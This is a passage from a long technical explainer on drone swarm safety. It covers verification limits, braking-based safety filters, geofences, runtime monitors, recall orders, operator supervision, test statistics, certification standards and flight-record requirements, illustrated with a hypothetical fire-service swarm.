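4. A program that could always predict collisions could therefore also predict whether any given calculation will ever finish. Computer scientists have long known that no program can do that.

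Real drones resemble the undecidable case because they constantly act on old information. But undecidability means that no single method works for every rule, and a maker only has to prove something about the rule it sells. Sangnier and colleagues also found that if a rule never prompts more than one robot to move in any arrangement, a program can determine whether the rule is safe, even with delays. Another program can check whether a rule meets this condition. Such a rule would be far too slow for a flock, but might suit drones that take turns at a landing pad. A maker that chose a rule nobody could check when a checkable one would have worked could not excuse itself just by saying that the problem was unsolvable.

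People can also write a proof themselves and have a computer check each step. Sangnier and colleagues report that handmade proofs about such robots have often contained errors, and that model checkers have found mistakes in published algorithms. They describe Pactole, a framework for the proof-checking program Coq. By 2017, researchers had used Pactole to confirm several results about robots that move freely on a plane. Some were methods for gathering all the robots at one point, and others were proofs that gathering is impossible from certain starting positions. These proofs do not need a grid, but a person has to devise them. They also treat robots as points that can share a location, which drones cannot do.

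### What the models leave out

In most of these models, robots jump from square to square, with no momentum and no wind to blow them off course. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* objects that the way robots physically move may be what produces an unforeseen group behaviour.

The Bordeaux flights show that a correct proof could be misleading. A proof that the simulated flock aligns at a gain of 0.1 would have been valid, but real drones with the same gain would still have been close to disorder.

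*Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* proposes models that combine a robot's separate modes, such as waiting and adapting, with equations for quantities that change continuously, such as position or time. A program then calculates a region that is certain to contain everything the robots could do within a set time. If the region contains no collision, the robots will not collide in that time. If it does contain one, the robots may still be safe, because the region usually also includes things they could not do.

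The example is a group of robots that synchronise their flashing lights. Each robot flashes when its clock reaches a limit, and the clock then restarts. Whenever one robot flashes, the others move their clocks forward, so the group gradually falls into step. Even here, the number of combined modes and transitions grows exponentially as robots are added, and the general problem is again undecidable. Modelling motion more realistically therefore usually limits proofs to fewer robots. Researchers in Bristol have instead tried to make the models more realistic by feeding simulation data into a model checker.

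Behaviour is harder to prove in advance when the rules are learned. The alpha algorithm has only four cases, depending on whether a robot is connected and which mode it is in, but a neural network that steers by camera or laser scanner has no such list. An engineer could write a proof about a simplified version of the network with a finite number of cases, but the proof would cover the real drone only if someone also showed that the simplified version allows everything the network might do.

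A proof holds only under its assumptions, whether the drones' rules were written or learned. For the fire service's drones, these might include limits on the number of aircraft, the wind speed and the message delay. An authority that approved the drones because of such a proof would need to see those limits in the operating manual and know who had to enforce them. The operator can count the drones before launch but can't see how late messages are arriving. The maker would have to build in either a check for delays or a safety filter that keeps the drones apart even when messages are late.

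## Can a swarm be kept within limits during flight?

A safety filter is onboard software that checks each command before a drone carries it out and changes any command that would break a limit. The filter does not depend on how the local rule works, so engineers can add one to a neural network as easily as to a written rule. But it has to run many times a second, so the limit must be simple. Most research concerns the minimum distance between two drones.

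### Enough room to brake

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, derive this limit from braking distance. Suppose two drones fly straight at each other with a closing speed *v*, the rate at which the gap between them shrinks. If they can brake at *a*₁ and *a*₂, cancelling the closing speed takes *v* ÷ (*a*₁ + *a*₂) seconds. The closing speed averages *v*/2 during that time, so the gap shrinks by:

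braking distance = *v*² ÷ (2 × (*a*₁ + *a*₂))

What is left of the gap *d* must be at least the minimum distance *D*. Rearranging gives the highest safe closing speed at any distance:

*v* ≤ √(2 × (*a*₁ + *a*₂) × (*d* − *D*))

Two drones flying straight at each other at 8 metres per second each close the gap at 16 metres per second. If each can brake at 6 metres per second squared, they need 16² ÷ 24, or about 10.7 metres, to stop. To stay at least 3 metres apart, they must begin braking when the gap is 13.7 metres. If neither reacts for a second, the gap first shrinks by another 16 metres, so they need 29.7 metres.

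| Distance between the drones | Highest safe closing speed (no delay) |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 20.2 m/s |
| 13.7 m | 16 m/s |
| 10 m | 13 m/s |
| 5 m | 6.9 m/s |
| 3 m | 0 m/s |

A control barrier function turns the condition into a single number, here the highest safe closing speed minus the actual one. For the two drones, the number is 4.2 at a distance of 20 metres and zero at 13.7 metres, the last point at which they can brake in time. The filter limits how fast the number may fall, and this limit tightens as the number approaches zero, where it may not fall at all. The filter then picks the command closest to the local rule's original command among those that meet this limit.

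In a simulation of 100 robots, each robot's calculation took about 8 milliseconds per step on a laptop, compared with 238 milliseconds for one central calculation for the whole group. Wang and colleagues also tested the filter on eight wheeled robots that had to swap places in a confined area. The robots' main controller did not account for collisions, and the filter kept them apart. *Safe certificate-based maneuvers for teams of quadrotors using differential flatness* (2017), by the same three researchers, reports tests with a team of quadcopters.

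The researchers prove that robots that start safe will stay safe if their positions are known accurately, their brakes are as strong as those in the model, and there is no delay.

### Which drone has to give way?

The condition concerns two drones, but each drone controls only its own motors. Wang and colleagues divide the required correction between the drones in proportion to how hard each can brake. If one can brake at 9 metres per second squared and the other at 3, the first makes three quarters of the correction.

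This division is safe only if both drones do their share. Suppose the two drones from the example are 13.7 metres apart and one of them flies on at 8 metres per second because its filter has crashed. Even if the other brakes in a straight line as hard as it can, the gap falls below 3 metres after about 0.8 seconds. The drones collide after about 1.1 seconds, at a closing speed of nearly 10 metres per second. To stay safe from a neighbour that does nothing, the working drone would have had to start braking when they were 24.3 metres apart, or 40.3 metres apart with a one-second delay. It would need even more room if the neighbour sped up towards it.

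A drone may not know how well its neighbour can brake. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, show that it can safely use an underestimate. Their software starts with the lowest plausible value and raises it after observing the neighbour accelerate harder. In their experiment, one large robot that could brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared met three small ones that could brake at 2. The small robots, which the paper says "carried more responsibilities", turned aside while the large one kept going.

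Other engineers use "responsibility" as a technical term. In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025), each drone's software calculates how much it would have to change that drone's command to keep it apart from another drone. The two drones exchange these numbers as bids, and the lower bidder becomes responsible for keeping them apart. The other can usually leave the pair out of its calculations, which reduces computing time and unnecessary swerving. The researchers tested the method only in simulation, with 3, 8 and 20 vehicles.

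In *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) give each drone in a pair a responsibility of 0 or 1, and at least one of the two must have a 1. Their safety proof also requires that no neighbour does anything more dangerous than the software assumed. A drone with sole responsibility must therefore not rely on the other to swerve too.

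*Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) defines responsibility as willingness to depart from one's desired course to keep everyone safe. The paper estimates this willingness from recorded behaviour and suggests using it to analyse crashes. An investigator would have to read the numbers carefully, because the formula gives 0 to a vehicle that does all the avoiding and 1 to a vehicle that does none.

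These numbers don't measure blame. If a drone responsible for turning fails to do so because its motor is broken, an investigator can use the assignment to identify which drone should have turned, but not to determine whether anyone neglected the motor. The way responsibility is divided can still be evidence about people, because someone chose the formula. For example, a maker who gave sole responsibility to drones with weak brakes would have to explain why.

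### When every pair is safe but the group is not

Avoiding one neighbour can mean flying towards another. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) simulated winged air taxis that cannot slow below 60 knots. Two of them, each with a filter, passed safely. The researchers then added a third. Each pair had enough room to avoid a collision if the remaining aircraft was ignored, but the aircraft came closer than the minimum distance even though all three manoeuvred to keep clear. Engineers call this a "leaky corner", and no efficient general method exists for finding all such situations in advance.

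Existing collision-avoidance systems for airliners also assume that only two aircraft are in conflict at once. That is usually true because air traffic control spaces aircraft out beforehand, but a dense swarm has no such spacing. Choi, Aloor and colleagues trained their aircraft to avoid having more than one neighbour within about twice the minimum distance, and left the most urgent conflict to the filter. They acknowledge that their safety condition covers only one aircraft's point of view and does not guarantee that that aircraft's neighbours won't come into conflict with each other.

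Wang and colleagues use emergency braking instead. If no command satisfies every limit, the robot brakes as hard as it can and waits. They prove that this is safe if the filter has always left each pair of robots enough room to stop completely. Leaving that room makes the filter intervene more. In a two-robot simulation, it overrode the main controller for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the ordinary version. Because the method requires stopping, a multicopter could use it but a winged drone could not.

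Braking can also leave robots in a deadlock. The 2017 software detects a deadlock when a robot stands still although its main controller is commanding it to move. It then shifts each robot's course to the same side, so that they circle one another clockwise. If no safe movement is left, the robots stay where they are.

In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) prevent deadlock by giving the robots different tendencies to yield before they meet. They prove that this works under certain conditions. But their method needs a central controller, and they tested it on simulated ground robots in straight corridors.

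### What if the positions are wrong?

A filter calculates distances from measured or reported positions. If each drone's position can be wrong by 3 metres, the true gap can be 6 metres smaller than the calculated one, and a 3-metre minimum no longer prevents a collision. An engineer can add those 6 metres to the minimum, so that the drones in the example begin braking at 19.7 metres, or at 35.7 metres with the delay. If a drone reports a position 200 metres from its true one, because of a fault or because someone has sent it false satellite signals, the error is too large for any reasonable margin.

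Laboratory tests usually avoid the problem of poor satellite reception. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a quadcopter ran its filter on board 250 times a second and flew around obstacles in three test flights, but an external motion-capture system supplied its position. The flights are good evidence that a small onboard computer is fast enough to run the filter, but little evidence of how the filter would cope with poor reception.

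### Fences and caps

A separation filter might have kept the fire service's drones from hitting each other in the helicopter case, but it would not have kept them inside the search area, because two drones a kilometre apart still satisfy a minimum distance. Keeping them inside the area requires a geofence, a boundary in the software that a drone must not cross.

The same braking calculation works for a fence, except that only the drone can brake. A drone from the example that flies straight at the fence must start braking 5.3 metres away, or 13.3 metres away with a one-second delay. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that uses barrier functions in this way. Outside researchers send their own programs to its robots, and the filter keeps the robots inside the work area and away from each other.

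False positions can also make a fence fail. If a satellite error shifts every drone's measured position by 30 metres in the same direction, the calculated gaps between the drones remain correct, but the whole swarm can cross the real boundary.

Keeping drones inside a fence can also conflict with keeping them apart. A drone at the boundary may have neighbours coming towards it and no safe way to turn. The developers must decide beforehand whether it should cross the fence or let a neighbour come too close. A collision between two small drones may be the lesser harm if a rescue helicopter is just outside the fence, but it may be much worse than a brief crossing if the drones are above a crowd.

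The simplest protection in the helicopter case would have been a cap on the number of drones. A swarm's behaviour can change with its size, so the launch software could have blocked an eleventh drone until someone had tested larger groups. A cap is harder to enforce in the air, where each drone can count only the drones whose signals it receives. Two crews might each launch ten drones that later meet and behave as one swarm of twenty.

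A drone can check the density around it more easily than the total number of drones in the swarm. At the density that gave Balázs and colleagues their best traffic flow, a drone away from the edges has about ten others within 50 metres. A maker could program each drone to slow down or move away if it counted many more than that.

Some researchers set limits for the group as a whole. The controller in *It Is Much Safer to Be Sparse than Connected* (2026) limits how much of the swarm may overlap a danger zone. It treats each robot as a blurred patch because the robot's exact position is uncertain. The measure of overlap squares the density, so two robots in the same place count four times as much as one. A test with six robots illustrated that a spread-out swarm can meet such a limit more easily than a dense one. However, spreading out makes drones harder to reach by radio.

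*Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports another experiment, in which a filter kept a group of small drones connected in flight. The calculations ran on one computer on the ground. The danger-zone controller was also central, and *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (2026) reports that there is still no systematic way to combine such group limits with distributed control. For now, a buyer who wants firm limits on the whole group may have to accept some central control.

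### Watching the assumptions

A runtime monitor is software that checks during flight whether the conditions the swarm's designers assumed still hold. If they no longer hold, the monitor can slow the drones, end the mission or alert a person, whereas a filter corrects individual commands.

Suppose the designers allowed for messages up to one second old and made the drones react at 29.7 metres. If a monitor detects that the delay has grown to two seconds, that distance is no longer enough at 8 metres per second. It is enough at about 5.4 metres per second, so the monitor could lower the speed limit to that. It could also lower the limit if position data worsened or the wind was strong.

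Group properties such as spread are harder to monitor. The drones can pass measurements along, but the reports arrive late and may leave out the drones that have strayed furthest. A drone that stops reporting may have crashed, flown out of range or just lost its transmitter.

### Does a recall order reach every drone?

Suppose the fire service's operator learns about the helicopter and orders all twenty drones home. Each drone that receives the order repeats it to its neighbours. If each copy has a 50 percent chance of getting through and the losses are independent, a drone that is sent ten copies has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing them all. But if the drone is behind a ridge, the ridge may block all ten. The operator most needs to recall the drones that have strayed furthest, which are also the most likely to miss the order.

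A maker can limit how far a drone flies after losing contact by having its permission to fly expire after, say, 30 seconds unless it receives a new signal. The drone then flies home or lands by itself. At 8 metres per second, it could travel 240 metres before its permission ran out. A shorter limit would bring stray drones back sooner, but it would also let brief interference end a search, and an enemy could ground a military swarm by jamming it. The drones also need a way to verify who sent an order, or anyone with a suitable transmitter could recall them.

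Stopping the swarm can also be dangerous. Suppose two drones fly in line, 10 metres apart, at 8 metres per second. If the front one receives the stop order and brakes a second before the other, the gap shrinks to 2 metres unless the rear drone's filter reacts first. A stopped multicopter may hover in the helicopter's path, and a winged drone has to circle. Landing could put the drones in the fire, and flying home could take all twenty across the helicopter's route and crowd them together at the landing site.

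The right order therefore depends on where the drones and the helicopter are. An operator needs more than one order available, and enough information to choose between them. A maker who advertises a stop button should be able to show how many drones received the stop command in tests, how long that took, and what the drones did next.

### Steering and supervising a swarm

*The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) compares two ways for one person to steer a swarm. Under direct control, the person pilots one drone or a few, and the rest arrange themselves around those. Under indirect control, the person sets a goal, for example by marking an area on a digital map. The researchers conclude from simulations that direct control is better suited to short manoeuvres and indirect control to longer missions.

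Their calculations also show that an operator trying to calm the drones could easily make them oscillate more by choosing gentler acceleration and braking. In one example, two drones hover 100 metres apart and have instructions to be 50 metres apart. They fly towards each other at 10 metres per second and start braking only when the gap reaches 50 metres. If they accelerate and brake at 10 metres per second squared, they overshoot and then swing between 40 and 60 metres apart. At half that acceleration, they swing between 30 and 70 metres apart.

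There is less evidence about how well people understand swarms. Saffre and colleagues cite an experiment that tested an "ecological" interface, which is designed to show the constraints on a task. Operators using it could control a drone swarm and resolve failures during a mission, including some that no fixed procedure would have solved. The OFFSET workload study did not test whether the commanders could predict what the swarm would do next.

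Saffre and colleagues also cite research on two forms of supervision. Under management by consent, the software assists and waits for the operator's approval. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action. Operators performed better under management by exception, plausibly because they had fewer decisions to make. But the researchers also list boredom and lapses of attention among the known problems of supervising automation, and an operator who isn't paying attention can't veto an action.

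The operator also needs enough time. Northrop's OFFSET swarm reported an item every two seconds. If a swarm proposed actions at that pace, an operator with ten seconds to veto each one would have about five decisions open at any moment. The log would look the same whether the operator had approved an action or never seen it.

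## What tests and documents could certify a swarm?

Before a swarm flies over a fire or a city, an authority has to decide whether it is safe enough. The maker can support its application with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a swarm, the evidence might include a proof about the local rule, simulations, and flight tests with and without broken drones. The maker has to explain why this evidence is enough, so that the authority can look for weak steps in the argument.

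Some of the fullest published work on safety evidence for a whole swarm is about the University of Bristol's cloakroom robots, which drive on the ground and are meant to handle coats at events for 50 to 10,000 people. A ground robot can stop when something goes wrong and doesn't have to cope with wind, so the results don't carry over directly to drones. But testers of both kinds of swarm must judge emergent behaviour from a limited number of tests.

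### From a list of hazards to a safety case

Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted their AERoS process from University of York guidance on machine learning. It has six stages:

1. The developers describe the robots, the building and the group behaviour they want, and list the hazards, such as a blocked escape route.
2. They turn the hazards into requirements with numbers. A safety engineer reviews these, and the developers try them out in simulation.
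3. They decide what data the robots may use and what the tests must cover. In the cloakroom, a robot can exchange data only with robots within 5 metres, and the tests have to include broken robots and different surroundings.
4. They write the local rule, or let a search algorithm produce it, and test whether the group does its job. They also record the reasons for their design.
5. They check the rule against the safety requirements, using whichever method suits each one. Model checking suits the share of robots standing still, whereas a failing wheel is easier to test than to model.
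6. They load the rule onto the real robots, write down how they expect reality to differ from the tests, and test again in a realistic setting where they can shut down the whole swarm.

Each of the six stages of AERoS produces part of the safety case, and developers who find a problem go back to an earlier stage. Abeywickrama and colleagues published AERoS without a worked example of all the stages. It also does not cover robots that learn, which they leave to other guidance.

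The list of expected differences in the last stage could matter after an accident, because it records what the developers foresaw and when. They would find it hard to claim that a failure on the list was unexpected. If the list were very short, an investigator would want to know how thoroughly they had looked for differences.

### Requirements that tests can and cannot check

The cloakroom requirements include the following:

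| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Standing still | Fewer than 10 percent of the robots have stood still for more than 10 seconds outside the delivery site at any given time |
| Guests | A robot within 3 metres of a guest moves at less than 0.25 metres per second |
| Hard collisions | Less than one a day at more than 0.5 metres per second, if all the robots work |
| Broken radios | Hard collisions increase by less than 0.1 percent if 10 percent of the robots lose all communication |
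| Supervision | Each trained worker monitors 5 to 20 robots |

Under the 10 percent limit, no robot may stand still in a group of five, but nine may in a group of 100. All nine could be in front of the same door, so the developers need a separate requirement for exits.

The requirement about broken radios is practically impossible to test. To tell a 0.1 percent increase in collisions from chance, testers would have to count millions of collisions while the radios worked and millions more while they were broken. At less than one collision a day, that would take thousands of years. Abeywickrama and colleagues offer the figures only as examples, but an authority that accepted such a requirement could not check whether the swarm met it.

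### Robots in front of the fire exit

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested whether five of the robots would keep a fire exit clear. Each robot wandered at random around a square arena 3.7 metres wide until it found one of three carriers, the platforms that hold the coats, then lifted it from below and took it to a strip along one wall. On the other side of the arena, a zone of 85 by 185 centimetres in front of the fire exit was off limits. Only one robot at a time was allowed in a 50-centimetre margin around this zone.

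The team tested the swarm in three ways, with each run lasting 200 seconds:

- 1,000 runs in a simple simulator, where robots recognised every object perfectly and carriers vanished on delivery;
- 10 runs in a detailed simulator with friction, collisions and noise, using the code that runs on the real robots;
- 5 runs with real robots, which cameras around the arena tracked.

Robots entered the exit zone in all three kinds of test. The table gives the average time per run for the detailed simulations and the physical runs.

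| | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the exit zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the margin | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the margin | 31 s | 80 s |

A developer could have predicted the failure from a floor plan, because nothing in the robots' behaviour steered them away from the exit. The exit zone covers about 11.5 percent of the floor. If five robots wandered evenly and independently over the whole arena, at least one would be in the zone for about 91 of the 200 seconds. The trials add a measurement of the reality gap for a group behaviour.

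That gap varied between measurements. The time in the exit zone was 1.6 times as long with real robots as in the detailed simulation, but the time with more than one robot in the margin was four times as long. A tester who corrected every simulated result by a factor of 1.6 would have predicted about 17 seconds of crowding in the margin instead of the actual 44. Developers therefore have to measure the gap separately for each requirement.

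Five physical runs are too few to measure the gap between simulation and reality well. Together they lasted less than 17 minutes, and because the robots choose their directions at random, any two runs will differ. Abeywickrama and colleagues expect the gap to shrink when averaged over many more runs, but physical tests cost too much for them to find out.

The cameras also failed to track robots at times, for instance when a robot was underneath a carrier. Position data was available 79 to 90 percent of the time, and the longest gap for one robot was 22.8 seconds. These gaps hardly matter when the swarm has already failed the test. But if the recorded data had shown no violations, a careful tester would have had to count the missing seconds as possible violations.

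### How much do clean runs prove?

A single robot in front of the fire exit is enough to show that the swarm can break the requirement. It is much harder to show that it won't. Suppose the team puts a radio beacon at the exit to keep robots away, as it proposes, and no robot enters the zone in the next five physical runs. If *p* is the long-term share of runs that fail, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is:

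chance of *n* clean runs = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A swarm that fails 45 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing five runs without a failure. At any higher failure rate, five runs would produce at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Five clean runs therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than about 45 percent.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still possible (95 percent confidence) |
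|---|---|
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent |

For large numbers of runs, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

The limit applies only to the conditions the testers sampled. All the cloakroom runs had five robots and three carriers, so even after 1,000 runs without a failure, the testers would know little about how the swarm would perform with fifty robots or a coat lying on the floor. If the runs were simulated, the 0.3 percent limit would apply only to the simulated robots.

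Small risks add up over the course of an event. A four-hour event contains 72 periods of 200 seconds. If each period has an independent 0.3 percent chance of a blocked exit, the chance of at least one blockage during the event is about 19 percent.

Some outdoor trials have had more repetitions. Phillips and colleagues tried 140 times to make robots collide. Their software detected every attempt, on average 3.2 seconds before the collision, and the robots avoided them all. By the same formula, the software could still miss up to about 2 percent of such attempts. This is strong evidence by the standards of swarm research, but it covers only the kinds of collision course the team tried.

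Aviation targets are far stricter. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* uses limits of one uncontrolled drone crash per 10 million flight hours and one collision involving several drones per billion hours. To show through flight tests alone that its drones meet the first limit, a maker would need about 30 million hours without a crash, which would take twenty drones flying day and night about 170 years.

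The framework instead derives the crash rate from the drone's parts. It assumes that a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours, and adds a monitor on separate hardware that should detect the failure and keep the drone under control. The monitor itself may fail dangerously once in 100 million hours. The calculation is:

crash rate = computer failure rate × share of failures missed + monitor failure rate

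To keep the rate below one crash in 10 million hours, the monitor has to catch more than 99.91 percent of the computer's failures. Testers could check this in a laboratory by causing about 3,300 faults. If the monitor caught them all, the testers could claim that figure with 95 percent confidence, but only for the kinds of fault they had thought of.

This replaces an impossible flight test with a feasible laboratory test, but the result depends on the assumed failure rates, and nobody has built the system yet. The target also applies to each drone separately, so in a group of 20, the chance that at least one crashes in a given hour is about 20 times higher than for a single drone.

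More importantly for a swarm, the framework calculates no overall rate for collisions between drones. Its diagram shows a collision occurring only if both planned and last-moment avoidance fail. In the proposed design, the software for both runs on the same computer, so one fault could disable them together, although the monitor is supposed to take over when that happens. An authority would want a collision rate before accepting the argument.

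### Searching for failures on purpose

Testing a swarm under every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Three group sizes, three kinds of weather and three kinds of fault make 27 combinations. To show that the failure rate is below 1 percent in each, a maker would need about 300 flights without a failure per combination, or roughly 8,000 in total. Researchers have therefore written programs that search for the conditions in which a swarm fails. Many of these programs use fuzzing, which repeatedly changes a system's inputs and concentrates on the changes that seem most likely to cause a failure.

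In *SwarmFlawFinder*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues applied fuzzing to four swarm algorithms in simulation. Their program disturbed a mission, estimated how much the disturbance had influenced each drone, and used that estimate to choose the next disturbance. A mission counted as failed if a drone crashed or the swarm took about twice as long as usual. After 24 hours on each algorithm, the program had found 42 flaws, all of which the algorithms' developers acknowledged.

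Some of these flaws could cause trouble even if nobody meant any harm. In one algorithm, drones bid for tasks, but the auction did not exclude crashed drones, so it could assign a task to one and wait indefinitely. Another algorithm measured the group's position by its centre, so the group could leave a slow drone far behind without the software detecting a problem.

Jung and colleagues started with 46 algorithms whose code was available. Twenty were incomplete or would not run, and another 22 lacked either cooperation between drones or a way to add outside objects. An authority searching a commercial swarm for flaws would need the maker's working code and a simulator to run it in, not just a sales brochure or a flight demonstration.

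A test that finds no weakness is only weak evidence that a swarm is safe. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) presents two programs that search for cases in which a false satellite position in one drone disrupts the flight of another. Both were run on the same two swarm algorithms. The first program had an average success rate of 48.8 percent on one algorithm and found nothing on the other. The second succeeded on both, at rates of 60.2 and 86.5 percent. A maker who had used only the first program could have truthfully reported that a thorough search found no such weakness in one of the algorithms.

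Both programs succeeded more often with larger swarms, which is a good reason to search at the largest size a maker wants to sell. But the percentages do not predict how often accidents will happen, because a search looks for the worst conditions regardless of how often they occur. A safety case needs a search to find flaws and a representative sample of missions to estimate how often the swarm fails.

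Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017), in *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, proposed searching for faults without an attacker, by evolving the surroundings in which the robots are tested. For the fire service's drones, such a search might vary the ridges, smoke columns and gusts until the flock broke up.

Testers also need to check whether a flaw found in a simulator exists in real aircraft, because otherwise a maker could dismiss it as a quirk of the simulator. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* describes a search program that was tested on two collision-avoidance algorithms, in two simulators and on small real drones, and revealed five design flaws.

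### Standards for one machine and for many

A technical standard could spare makers and authorities from negotiating all this for each product. But as Abeywickrama and colleagues noted in 2023, the ISO standards for service and industrial robots cover individual robots, not safety properties that emerge in a swarm.

Newer aviation documents have similar limits. The *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026), from the international standards organisation ASTM, helps applicants describe which tasks belong to the pilot and which to the aircraft. According to a note in the guide, it is implicitly based on one pilot in charge of one aircraft and does not explicitly address one person controlling several. Applicants with several aircraft must judge how much of it applies. The drone framework with the 99.91 percent figure builds on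 the older ASTM standard for software monitors, which also covers only a single drone.

Some new standards projects concern groups of drones. The list kept by IEEE's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Applications and Communications Standards Committee* includes projects on flight paths for drones that inspect power lines together and on secure communication for light shows, but no title about the safety of a swarm's group behaviour. ASTM's planned *New Practice for Drone Show Operations* is to cover navigation, geofences, communications and operating procedures. A comparison in Europhysics News describes centrally controlled groups, such as light shows, as easier to test and certify. A standard for light shows could therefore help the companies that run them without covering the interactions that make a decentralised swarm hard to predict.

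A working group sponsored by NASA is studying the related problem of how a few operators can safely oversee many aircraft. In February 2026 it was still developing its evaluation framework and its measures of workload and safety, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026). Its results would help show whether one person can supervise twenty aircraft. But twenty delivery drones on separate routes could pass such an evaluation without ever reacting to one another, so a swarm would need further tests.

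Chinese organisations have addressed group testing more directly. He, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Comprehensive Test Standard for UAV Swarm*, write that traditional tests cannot assess abilities that emerge from the group, and that no system of swarm test standards yet existed. They propose one with 11 kinds of technical test, including one for emergence, but do not specify how to carry out that test.

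More detailed instructions followed in September 2025 in *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems*, a standard from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control. It covers tests of cooperating drones, ground vehicles and boats. Testers begin with simulation, then connect real hardware to a simulator, and finally run physical trials, with a review before each new stage. The tests include late messages, lost satellite positioning and failed machines.

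The standard also requires that no more than 1 percent of the test data be missing and that the machines' clocks agree to within 10 milliseconds. The Bristol tracking data would not have met the first limit, because 10 to 21 percent of its positions were missing.

Three features make the CICC standard less useful for certifying a swarm:

- It requires at least three combinations of weather and light: clear by day, rain at dusk and fog at night. If a swarm failed only in the last of these, testers could not tell whether fog or darkness was to blame.
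- It measures how many conflicts between machines the software avoided, as a share of the conflicts identified in the plan. A conflict that nobody identified does not lower the score.
- It sets neither a pass mark for that score nor a number of repetitions. Five successful runs and 1,000 could produce the same 100 percent.

Even the terms for swarm size vary. The CICC standard puts groups of more than 20 machines in its largest class, whereas He and colleagues call any swarm of fewer than 64 drones small. A swarm of 50 drones would be in the largest class under one scheme and small under the other, so a certificate should give the number of drones.

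### What a certificate would have to state

The people who use a swarm need to know what the evidence covers, whatever form the permission to fly takes under aviation law. Suppose the company that makes the fire service's drones has now tested them in groups of up to twenty. The invented entries below show what a certificate could contain and who or what would enforce each limit.

| Subject | Invented entry | Enforced by |
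|---|---|---|
| Number | 5 to 20 drones | Launch software |
| Density | No more than ten other drones within 50 metres of any drone | Each drone, by slowing down or moving away |
| Weather | Wind up to 8 metres per second, no rain, daylight | Operator |
| Message delay | Up to one second at full speed | Monitor on each drone |
| Faults | Two dead drones, or one that hovers in place and keeps transmitting | Monitors, by ending the mission if there are more |
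| Software | The same version and settings on every drone | Launch software |

The number of drones needs a lower limit because drones drop out during a mission, and a swarm that works with twenty may not work with four. Density needs a separate entry because twenty drones that fly safely over a valley may be too close together above a single house.

The certificate should state whether the maker tested the weather limits together with the other limits. Drones that can fly in strong wind or with late messages may fail when both happen at once. For the fire service, the limits should also cover heat and smoke, which a general weather rating would leave out.

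The AERoS requirements specify both the fault and the share of the group affected, including complete communication failure in 10 percent of the robots and the failure of half the wheels in 50 percent. They are more useful than a promise that the swarm "tolerates the loss of 10 percent of its drones", which would be too vague because a half-broken robot can hinder the group more than one that has stopped working completely.

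Two software versions can be unsafe together even if each is safe on its own. For example, drones with the old version might turn right when they meet another drone head-on, while drones with the new version turn left. Two old drones pass each other safely, and so do two new ones, but if an old drone meets a new one, both move to the same side. A group of twenty can contain 19 different mixtures of two versions, even counting only how many drones run each. The launch software should refuse to start a mixed group unless the maker has tested the mixtures. Two neighbouring fire services with different versions would need the same check before their drones shared an area.

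The certificate should also list the changes that require new evidence:

- a change to the local rule or any of its settings, including a repair;
- retraining of a neural network, since this can alter its behaviour in situations that the developers did not mean to change;
- a different radio, sensor or computer;
- a change in weight or motors that affects how fast a drone can brake;
- a larger group, a higher density or a new kind of site.

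Repairs belong on the list because fixes can conflict with each other. When Jung and colleagues fixed the flaws they had found, each fix worked on its own. But in one algorithm, two fixes conflicted when the team applied them all together, and two flaws remained, so the team had to adjust the settings by hand and test again. In *Designing robot swarms*, Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024) call the design of large swarms for the real world "a mess", a term from systems research for a set of connected problems that people cannot solve one at a time.

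New hardware can invalidate a safety guarantee even if the software stays the same. Phillips and colleagues built on methods that had worked in simulation, and found that how well their safety software performed depended heavily on the platform that ran it. They needed data from extensive outdoor trials before a full deployment could be safe. A maker who switched to a cheaper radio would have to repeat at least the trials that measured message delays.

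Not every change needs a complete new set of tests. A new coat of paint normally needs none, unless the drones recognise one another by camera. The authority and the maker can agree in advance which tests each kind of change requires. A maker who then sold an altered swarm without those tests could not claim that the certificate was unclear.

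## How can a swarm's failure be traced to its causes?

When a swarm causes harm, investigators have to work backwards to the decisions behind it. They need records of what each drone did and a way to tell which decisions made a difference.

### What the drones have to record

To find out why a drone turned, an investigator has to run its local rule again with the information the drone had at the time. Each drone therefore needs to store:

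- its sensor readings and calculated position;
- the messages it sent and the messages it received;
- the command its software chose and the movement that followed;
- its software version and settings, including the numbers in any neural network;
- the time of each entry, from a clock that all the drones share.

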